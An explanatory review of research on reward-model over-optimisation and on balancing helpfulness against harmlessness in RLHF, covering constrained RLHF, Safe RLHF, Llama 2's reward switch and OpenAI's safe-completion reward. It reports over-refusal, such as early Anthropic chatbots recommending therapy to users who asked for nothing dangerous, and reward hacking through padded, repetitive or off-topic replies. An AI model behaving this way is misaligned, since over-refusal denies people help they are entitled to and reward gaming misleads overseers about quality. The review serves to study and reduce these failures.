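A developer using a single reward model can stop training when the ratings start to drop. This is harder with several reward models, because one may stop helping while another is still useful, so no single stopping time suits both. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) carried out what they believed was the first study of over-optimisation in composite reward models, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

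They used DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, read five utterances and had to produce the next one. There were about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 for testing. Two rewards compared the model's utterance with what the person had actually said next:

- *METEOR* is a formula that gives credit for matching words, synonyms and phrasing.
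- *Intent* comes from a classifier that sorts utterances into types such as informing, asking and directing. An utterance earns 1 if its type matches the person's and 0 otherwise.

The researchers computed the evaluation score by rescaling six other measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them. Three measured word overlap with the person's utterance, and the other three measured diversity, for instance by counting distinct words. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on each reward separately, with no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. The reward value at the peak is the *proxy point*.

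The evaluation score limits what these experiments can prove. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that they looked for a measure that would eventually decline under both rewards, and that they weren't trying to model human preferences. They therefore built proxy points into the experiment, which can test only whether a training method finds those points and stays at them.

A proxy point found by training on one reward can be wrong for the pair, because training on one reward usually changes the other as well. Suppose, for example, that two rewards a and b both start at 0, and that each helps until it reaches 2 and then does harm:

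$$\text{quality} = 10 - (a-2)^2 - (b-2)^2$$

If b stays at 0 while a developer trains on a alone, quality peaks at a = 2, which is the right limit. If b rises by half a point for every point of a, quality keeps improving past a = 2, because b is still approaching its own best value, and peaks at a = 2.4. If b falls by half a point instead, the drop in b lowers quality more and more, so the peak comes earlier, at a = 0.8. A developer who measured each limit while the other score fell this way, and set both at 0.8, would get a quality of 7.1, although 10 is possible with both at 2.

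Moskovitz and colleagues looked for a joint proxy point by plotting the evaluation score against both rewards, using data from the single-reward runs, and fitting a smooth surface. The highest point on the surface differed from the pair of separate proxy points. In their main experiments they set targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The surface's peak was an estimate, because no run had reached it when they chose it. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, but they did not vary that correlation. Quality may depend on the combination of scores in a way that would shift the peak even if the rewards were uncorrelated.

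### Holding each reward at its target

The remedy is to stop maximising the rewards. In its most successful form, training keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point, on condition that each reward reaches its target. The standard way to handle such conditions is to give each one an adjustable weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. With v₁ and v₂ for the average METEOR and intent scores and θ₁ and θ₂ for their targets, the objective is

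$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mu_1 (v_1 - \theta_1) + \mu_2 (v_2 - \theta_2)$$

The policy changes to increase this quantity, while the multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ change to decrease it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The model replies to a batch of conversation snippets, and a program computes the two rewards and the divergence from the starting model.
2. The program compares each average reward with its target. If METEOR averages 0.20 against a target of 0.23, its multiplier goes up in proportion to the shortfall. If it averages 0.25, the multiplier goes down.
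3. PPO updates the model using a mixture of three advantages, one for closeness to the starting model and one for each reward.

The mixture is

$$A = (2 - s_1 - s_2)A_{\text{KL}} + s_1 A_1 + s_2 A_2$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the multipliers squeezed into a fixed range, which keeps noise from making them swing too widely. When both rewards are far below target, s₁ and s₂ approach 1 and nearly all the weight goes to the rewards. When both are on target, the weight moves to staying close to the starting model. The weights in this composite therefore change throughout training, so nobody has to pick a fixed exchange rate between METEOR and intent. Developers can use the same device to keep a safety score within a limit.

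Moskovitz and colleagues compared several versions with ordinary PPO:

| Method | What training aims for | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted distance from the targets | None |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | At least its target |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum | At most its target |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Equal to its target |

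The two methods that stay close to the starting model had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. In μ-PPO, a reward that passes its target only loses its weight, and the intent score drifted above its target. In ξ-PPO, the weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive score back down. All-PPO kept both rewards below their targets but did less well, and in one run its multipliers and rewards swung back and forth. The researchers suspect that training is unstable when it has to raise a reward and cap it at the same time.

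The comparison was reasonably fair, since ordinary PPO used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. When the researchers trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its performance better than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

Setting the targets 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner. When the targets were 10% higher, training kept raising the rewards past the point where this helped, and the model ended up worse. Targets from the joint surface also did better than the two separate proxy points, which is the paper's most direct evidence that limits found one reward at a time are wrong for the pair.

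### Searching for the targets in one run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so the researchers also let the targets move during training. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that uses only the score at each point. For two rewards, it keeps three pairs of targets. ξ-PPO trains towards each pair, and the program records the evaluation score. It then replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. If the worst pair is 0.44 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR, for example, and the others are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.22), the midpoint is (0.47, 0.21) and the new pair is (0.50, 0.21). Depending on the score there, the search goes further in that direction, pulls back, or shrinks the triangle around the best pair.

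Some pairs of targets are impossible to reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers therefore started the search near the untrained model's scores and gave each pair at most an eighth of the run. The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final run of 128,000 steps each. The search reached a strong evaluation score, although in one example it settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the range of reachable targets was small, so a starting triangle had a fair chance of including a good pair by luck. The search would be much harder with five or ten rewards, which they didn't try.

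### The need for a measure one can trust

Every version of the method needs access to the true objective, as its designers acknowledge, because the proxy points can't be found without knowing when the replies start to get worse. In a real chatbot, this would mean pausing training now and then to collect human ratings.

These experiments used the same evaluation score to set the targets and judge the results. They also used it to help choose the weights for ordinary PPO, so the comparison between methods is still valid, but the score was no longer a held-out measure. It doesn't establish whether people would have preferred the replies, and the sample outputs aren't encouraging. In one, a speaker is upset that New York University has turned him down. The person in the original conversation says how sorry she is, but the ξ-PPO model replies "What did you do?" and the ordinary PPO model asks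 what he was trying to hide.

The later *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the constrained method as a baseline. It replaced the METEOR and intent rewards with a learned reward model and used a gold model to locate the proxy point. Because it used only one reward, it does not show how well the method works with several learned ones. *InfoRM* (2024) tries to reduce the need for outside judgements by computing a warning sign of over-optimisation from the reward model's internal representation of replies. Developers could use this warning to decide when to collect ratings, but they would still need a trusted measure to check whether it is right.

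### Rebuilding a learned reward from length, repetition and relevance

Learned reward models are hard to inspect, so it isn't obvious what they reward. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to find out by building an imitation from simple parts. They trained a chatbot on this hand-written reward and checked every 500 steps whether the chatbot's score from a learned model rose too. They used StarlingRM-34B, a strong openly available reward model, as the gold standard. If both scores kept rising together over 5,000 steps, the hand-written reward had captured something the gold standard also rewarded.

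They started with length, because earlier research had found that both human raters and reward models favour long answers, and added parts as problems appeared:

- *Length* is the number of words divided by 100.
- *Non-repetition* is the share of three-word sequences in the reply that are distinct.
- *Relevance* measures how similar the reply is to the question, using a network that turns texts into vectors.
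- *Question type* separates open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, from closed ones, such as how many films there are in a series. For closed questions, the reward drops length and relevance to the question and uses similarity to a reference answer.

They multiplied the parts, which worked better than adding them. With addition, a very long reply can make up for being irrelevant, whereas multiplication brings the whole reward near zero when relevance is near zero.

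The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on questions from Anthropic's collection of conversations. A rank correlation of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the hand-written reward did. GPT-4 judged the wins and the relevance of each sentence. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Reward | Rank correlation with gold score | Average tokens | Relevant sentences | Win rate |
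|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 126 | 85.9% | 15.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% | 16.9% |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% | 23.2% |
| All of these, with question type | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% | 23.4% |
| Gold model | – | 220 | 85.3% | 29.1% |

Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it. An earlier study by Singhal and others had found that a reward for length could account for much of the apparent benefit of training on human feedback, but according to Kim and Seo, that study trained for at most 400 steps. The two results are compatible because making a brief answer fuller can help, and the damage appears later, when the bot is padding its answers.

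The non-repetition factor stops a bot from earning reward by repeating itself, but the bot still earns more for every new phrase, however irrelevant. This is because a reply of w words contains w − 2 three-word sequences, so for any reply of reasonable length, multiplying the two parts gives almost exactly the number of distinct sequences divided by 100. Kim and Seo saw the bot add off-topic material, which the relevance factor largely stopped.

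Unlike the early chatbot studies, this experiment compares one, two and three rewards with the same judge. The gold score followed the reward more closely with each addition, but Kim and Seo chose each component to block a shortcut that the previous version had left open. Their results support adding a component that penalises a known shortcut, not the broader claim that more components are safer.

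The length reward also shows that a held-out measure can share the flaw it is meant to detect. On Vicuna-Bench, where GPT-4 judges the replies, the bot trained only on length scored 67.5, compared with 50.0 for its starting model and 59.4 and 61.3 for bots trained on two of the learned reward models. Kim and Seo attribute this result to GPT-4's preference for long answers. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also judges, the length bot scored 3.4, below its starting model's 3.9.

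A second experiment, with questions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, also measured performance on a wide range of other language tasks. Training with the gold model gave the highest win rate, 44.0%, up from 23.2% before training, but halved the score on the other tasks, from 34.9 to 17.3. The full hand-written reward raised the win rate to 37.2% and left the other tasks at 34.9. The gold-trained bot had lost general ability, though part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counts overlap with reference answers and so gives less credit to a correct answer inside a long reply. When the researchers assigned question types at random, the hand-written reward did worse on both measures, at 34.8% and 28.4, so sorting the questions by type helped.

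The full reward was nevertheless poor at predicting which of two replies people would prefer. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it chose correctly 59.5% of the time, against 85.1% for the gold model. A reward's accuracy on fixed pairs is evidently different from how safe it is to train against. The reward also used reference answers for closed questions and GPT-4 to sort the questions, which an ordinary reward model does not have. The gold model's scores cannot replace human judgments. In longer runs with two other chatbots, the gold score stopped rising after about 5,000 steps for the smaller one and 2,000 for the larger. The experiment covers only general helpfulness, so a reward of this kind may work less well for safety or reasoning.

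### Training an overall score and attribute scores together

A developer can also ask people to rate each reply on several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and train a reward model to predict the ratings. Intuitively, such a model should be harder to exploit, because a policy would have to do well on every attribute. But detailed ratings are scarce, so attribute models tend to be less accurate than models trained on plentiful comparisons between replies. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train both kinds of model as one network.

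The network turns a prompt and reply into a vector f(x, y). Two small output layers, or heads, read this vector. One produces an overall score r, trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. The other produces a list of attribute scores **m**, trained to match human ratings **a**. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \lVert \mathbf{m}(x',y') - \mathbf{a} \rVert^2$$

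averaged over each dataset. Here y_c is the reply that raters chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Both errors adjust the shared vector, so it has to represent the attributes as well as the overall preference. Once trained, the network can supply the overall score, the average attribute score or a mean of the two.

To test the joint reward model on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers trained it on one collection of comparisons and took the chatbot's prompts from another. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on the second collection, scored the replies. The reward models and the chatbot used Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Under the joint model, the gold score rose steadily with both PPO and best-of-n, which used up to 405 replies, and ended well above the scores for the alternatives. ODIN, which separates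 length from quality, did slightly better under best-of-n but got worse under PPO, so correcting for length alone wasn't enough. GRM, which keeps the reward model's ability to generate text, improved under PPO but got worse under best-of-n.

When the researchers used a larger reward model, Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary comparison-based model nor GRM showed clear signs of hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, so these results don't show that such prompts always cause it. The joint model still scored higher.

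Joint training also improved accuracy. In one Mistral comparison, the attribute head scored 79.9 on RewardBench, against 66.0 for an attribute model trained alone. A 7-billion-parameter version with learned attribute weights beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same attribute ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8. But on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, two of the four attribute heads did worse than their separately trained counterparts.

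Zhang and colleagues support the design with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The average is at least cr − ε, where r is the overall score and c and ε are constants. However, because the theorem assumes that the vectors have bounded length, some ε satisfies the inequality for any two heads, so the result is informative only if ε is small. The assumptions also allow c to be zero. And the bound applies only to the average of predicted scores, so a reply could do terribly on one attribute, or receive undeservedly high scores from the attribute head, without violating it.

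The experiments only partly support the idea that scoring several attributes makes a reward harder to hack. The direct test is to train separate overall and attribute models and add their scores, so that the policy has to do well on all of them. That combination improved steadily under PPO, but under best-of-n it did worse than the overall score alone, apparently because the attribute model was inaccurate. The joint network's overall score worked about as well alone as it did combined with the attribute scores, so the protection can't have come from making the policy balance several scores. More likely, training on attribute ratings helped the reward model detect differences that comparisons alone had not captured.

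## Helpfulness and harmlessness in one assistant

A general assistant has to do what people ask but also refuse some requests. For a dangerous request, the reply that scores best on helpfulness may score worst on harmlessness. The AI company Anthropic measured this conflict in 2022, and developers have since tried several ways of combining the two scores.

### Anthropic's measurements

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot to help with a task and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping with a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

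The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranging from all one to all the other. Random guessing would pick the right reply half the time, but reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than that on the other kind. This makes sense because the harmful reply to a dangerous request is often the one that does what the user asked.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could judge both qualities, and larger models did so better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a mixed model in effect learns to separate reasonable requests from harmful ones, then scores replies to the former for helpfulness and replies to the latter for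 harmlessness, and that larger models are better at separating the requests.

The chatbots had more trouble, and at an earlier stage of the project many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easy. A bot can probably get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to harmful requests, and it only has to learn which requests are harmful. Helpful replies take much more skill. The scores fit this account, because the bot's harmlessness had reached the top of the range found in the human comparisons while its helpfulness was still well inside its range. Training had probably passed the proxy point for harmlessness before it reached the one for helpfulness.

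The team's method of collecting data made this worse. Because workers always continued with the more harmful reply, conversations got steadily worse, and after the first turn the reward model's training data had no examples of good replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted a bot that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator", but their data could only teach a bot what to avoid. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead. The final assistant was still very helpful and much harder to provoke than a bot trained on helpfulness alone.

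The stock refusal was a trade-off if the harmlessness score was only meant to measure whether a reply does harm, but reward hacking if the score was meant to favour the negotiator's reply. The advice to see a therapist is harder to defend, because most of those users had asked for nothing dangerous. Turning away legitimate requests like theirs is called *over-refusal*.

### Three replies and a fixed weight

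Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. A chatbot could refuse, give step-by-step instructions, or outline the common methods and explain how to protect a car. The table gives each reply made-up scores between 0 and 1.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal sum | Safety weighted six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
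| Outline | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the outline has the higher total. With safety weighted six times as heavily as helpfulness, the refusal has the higher total, 6.1 to 6.0, even though neither response's helpfulness or safety score has changed. The outline is 0.1 less safe than the refusal, which now lowers its total by 0.6, and its greater helpfulness adds only 0.5.

If w is the weight on safety, the outline beats the instructions when w is above 0.375 and beats the refusal when w is below 5. This range is wide, but a developer who raises the weight each time testers find a harmful reply could still end up above 5. The upper limit also varies between requests. If the outline's safety score were 0.8, the refusal would win at any weight above 2.5. Because the same fixed weight applies to every request, a weight high enough to stop the worst answers may cause needless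 refusals elsewhere.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta took a different approach with its Llama 2 chatbots. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used only one of the two scores for each reply:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or if } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

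The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe reply. If the question about car thieves is untagged, the refusal and the outline get their helpfulness scores, 0.1 and 0.6. The instructions fall below the safety threshold, so they get their safety score, 0.1, and the outline scores highest by a wide margin. If the question is tagged, only safety counts, and the refusal outscores the outline by 1.0 to 0.9 however useful the outline is. Over-refusal under this rule therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developers tag.

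A small error by the safety model near the threshold can also change which reply training favours. On an untagged prompt, instructions with a safety score of 0.14 receive a reward of 0.14, but instructions with a safety score of 0.16 receive their full helpfulness score of 0.9, more than the outline receives.

In *Llama 2*, human raters compared the helpfulness of the finished chatbots with that of other open and closed models on about 4,000 prompts. This comparison can't show how much the switch contributed, because the models also differ in their data, size and other training.

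### Safe RLHF's constraint

A developer can choose how safe the replies must be and let training find the weight, as *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, when asked how to become a serial killer, one bot gave a full answer and another refused and mentioned the legal risks. The workers could rank the first as more helpful and the second as more harmless without deciding which quality mattered more.

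The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness data trained a *cost model*, C, which gives more harmful replies a higher score. A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which scores learned from comparisons lack. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to create one. They imagined a reply exactly on the border, with a cost of 0, and treated each label as a comparison with it. For each pair, training minimises

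$$-\ln \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the more harmful reply, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two replies in order, and the other two push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it.

Ideally, the cost would be zero or less for every reply to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

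$$\text{maximise } J_R = \text{average } R \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \text{average } C + d \le 0$$

The constant d sets how far below zero the average cost must be. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the device that Moskovitz and colleagues used to hold rewards at their targets, turns this into

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the chatbot's parameters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, gives the update for λ as

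$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$$

where α sets the step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5 over the limit, λ rises to 1.05. If the cost is 0.5 under the limit, λ falls to 0.95. The steps grow with λ: at λ = 4, the same excess raises it to about 4.9. The update works on the logarithm, so λ always stays positive. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the training loss also includes a division by 1 + λ. With λ at 4, a fifth of the weight then falls on helpfulness and four fifths on cost, and a large λ doesn't make the updates to the chatbot larger.

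### What an average limit allows

To apply this rule to the question about car thieves, suppose that the average safety score must be at least 0.85, and ignore the KL penalty. The outline scores 0.9, so the most helpful policy can give the instructions once in every 16 replies and the outline otherwise. Its average safety is exactly 0.85, and its average helpfulness is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the outline alone. If the minimum is 0.95, the best policy gives the outline half the time and refuses the other half.

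The multiplier settles at 0.375 in the first case and at 5 in the second, the two weights at which a pair of replies ties. The learned weight can therefore still lead to harmful answers or over-refusal, depending on the limit. The average is also taken over all prompts, so very safe replies to questions about cooking can offset unsafe replies to questions about weapons.

Some later methods change this limit on the average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces it with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD puts a condition on the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for breaking the limit.

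Dai and colleagues applied their method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. From the second round on, researchers attacked the chatbot to find new prompts for training. Human evaluators rated the final chatbot significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier use of the method on the same chatbot, also reports less harmful responses to hostile prompts. However, a learned cost model scored the harm, so the human ratings are better evidence.

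The improvement in both qualities shows that Alpaca-7B started well below the Pareto front, but not that a learned multiplier works better than a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tested that more directly by comparing their method with a fixed-weight version, and they report that theirs handled the conflict between the two qualities better.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

In the example with a limit of 0.85, the multiplier should settle at 0.375. Just above that value, the outline scores highest, so the chatbot moves towards giving only outlines. Its safety then exceeds the limit, and the multiplier falls. Once the multiplier drops below 0.375, the instructions score highest, so the chatbot moves towards giving them and the multiplier rises again. A KL penalty makes the chatbot's shifts more gradual, but the multiplier still responds only after the chatbot has changed.

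Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a simpler case. One player changes a number x to increase the product xy, and the other changes y to decrease it. At each step, x goes up by αy and y goes down by αx, where α is the step size. The solution is x = y = 0, but the pair spirals away from it because each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². With α at 0.1, the pair is 64% further away after 100 steps.

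The average of all the positions can still be close to the solution, and the usual theory for such methods covers only that average. This is little help to a developer, who releases the last version of a chatbot rather than an average of all versions.

Li and colleagues use an *optimistic* method, which bases each update on a forecast. In each round it computes a provisional policy and multiplier, then uses them to make the real updates. In their experiments, the multiplier's update replaces the latest gradient g_t with

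$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If replies fell short of the safety limit by 0.5 in the last round and by 0.3 in this one, the multiplier changes as if the shortfall were already 0.1, so it slows down before the chatbot reaches the limit. In a toy problem with one prompt and two replies, the ordinary method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one settled on the best policy.

They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the distance between the latest policy and the best one shrinks towards zero at a steady rate. The distance here combines the KL divergence between the two policies with the squared error in the multipliers. The proof assumes that

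- some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare;
- all the rewards stay within fixed bounds;
- the starting model gives every allowed reply at least some minimum probability;
- each update is exact, and training can set the probability of every reply separately.

The last condition doesn't hold for a real chatbot, where changing one parameter affects many replies. For that case, Li and colleagues prove the weaker result that the final policy ends up within some distance of the best one the network can represent. This result requires small parameter changes to have limited effects on the log-probabilities of replies, and each update to land close to the exact one. The guaranteed distance depends on the size of the update errors and on the minimum probability of a reply. Any particular reply of several hundred words is extremely unlikely, so the guarantee may be very loose in practice.

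Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*, choosing large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary one ended up less safe. This is good evidence that the new method works with badly chosen step sizes, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned multiplier would oscillate. They used the same reward and cost models for training and final evaluation, so there was no held-out measure. Convergence also doesn't improve the limit itself. In the car example, a method that converges perfectly still gives the instructions once in every 16 replies.

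### OpenAI's product of two scores

OpenAI used to train its chatbots either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that a request's wording could decide the outcome. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutral technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused when the same question sounded a little more suspicious. OpenAI's newer method, *safe-completion training*, evaluates the reply instead of the user's intent.

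The method starts with examples that teach the chatbot to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward is a product:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goals in another way, such as explaining a refusal well and offering safer alternatives.

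In the car example, the products are 0.10 for the refusal, 0.09 for the instructions and 0.54 for the outline. The outline gets the highest reward, as it does with an equal sum, but a developer can't set a weight too high here, because doubling every safety score would double every reward and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking depends on the ratios between scores. The outline's safety score is a tenth lower than the refusal's, but it is six times as helpful, so its safety score would have to fall below about 0.17 for the refusal to get the higher reward.

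One weakness of a product is that a reply with no helpfulness earns nothing. If the refusal's helpfulness were 0 instead of 0.1, it would earn the same reward as a severe violation, and less than the instructions. The method therefore relies on giving a good refusal some credit for helpfulness. A product also lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety, although Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy. If the instructions scored 0.65 for safety, they would earn 0.59 and beat the outline. Only a safety score of 0 rules out a reply completely, so the grader has to give 0 to every serious violation.

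The researchers tested the method on two pairs of models. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions but which differs from o3 in many other ways. A language model graded the replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly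 harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale by definition gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and gave higher marks for safety advice and alternatives, which the new reward had encouraged. The scores also covered only the safe replies.

Human reviewers provided a more independent check. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

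| Comparison | Rated safe, older method | Rated safe, safe completions | Older method more helpful | Safe completions more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons for helpfulness were ties. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which reply better balanced the two qualities.

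These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying is better than adding, because the controlled pair also differed in their training examples and in what the rewards measured. A weighted sum that gave the same credit for a well-explained refusal might have done about as well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also focuses on the content of refusals, training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes what a refusal contains without changing the decision to refuse.

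### Looking for the conflict inside a reward model

Better refusals would only partly solve the problem if reward models couldn't learn both helpfulness and harmlessness at once. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for signs of a conflict between the two inside the networks. They used Anthropic's comparisons to train 54 reward models from six small language models with between about 100 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed version of each model, with three runs per version.

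They then looked for the neurons that mattered most for each quality. A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's layers, and its *activation* is the number it produces for a given text. They averaged each neuron's activation over the relevant comparisons and selected the top 10%. To test what these neurons did, they set the activations to zero (*ablated* the neurons) and measured how often the reward model still picked the right reply.

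Neuron ablation lowered the harmless-only models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful-only models, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for one quality also suppress the other.

The results on XSTest suggest a simpler explanation. This test includes dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as those with an alarming word. The table shows how often the reward models scored the right reply higher, before and after ablation.

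| Reward model | Should refuse, before | Should refuse, after | Should answer, before | Should answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 98.7% | 71.2% | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpful-only | 11.5% | 27.5% | 91.4% | 70.1% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

The "before" columns show over-refusal, with the harmless-only models scoring the refusal higher for about 94% of the harmless requests. But after ablation, every figure moves towards 50%, the result of guessing. If a model is wrong 94% of the time, almost any damage that makes its choices more random will raise its accuracy. Tanwar and Atanasova found that ablation pushed the scores closer to zero, which fits this explanation. Ablating randomly chosen neurons had less effect, so the selected neurons do matter, but the gains on the opposite task are weak evidence that those neurons had been suppressing anything.

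The same caution applies to the harmless-only models' better results on tests where the wrong reply is superficially attractive. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But a reward model with a general bias against helpful-looking replies would also do well on tests where those replies are wrong, and the harmless-only models often chose the worse reply on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness, with accuracy as low as 16%.

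The lists of important neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Lists chosen at random from the same layers overlapped by 30%. When the researchers ablated the shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. These results alone don't show that the two qualities conflict, because neurons that are highly active on any text would appear on both lists, and removing them would harm performance on almost any task.

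A further experiment tested whether the shared neurons carried different information for the two qualities. The researchers copied activations into the mixed model, first from the helpful-only model and then from the harmless-only model, and compared the effects on accuracy. They scored each comparison +1 if accuracy changed in the same direction and −1 if it didn't. On harmlessness tasks, shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two sources usually moved the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the average for shared neurons was close to zero, at −0.04. The harmlessness result is the study's best evidence of a conflict inside the network, but it is also roughly what one would expect when the source models give opposite answers, as they do on XSTest.

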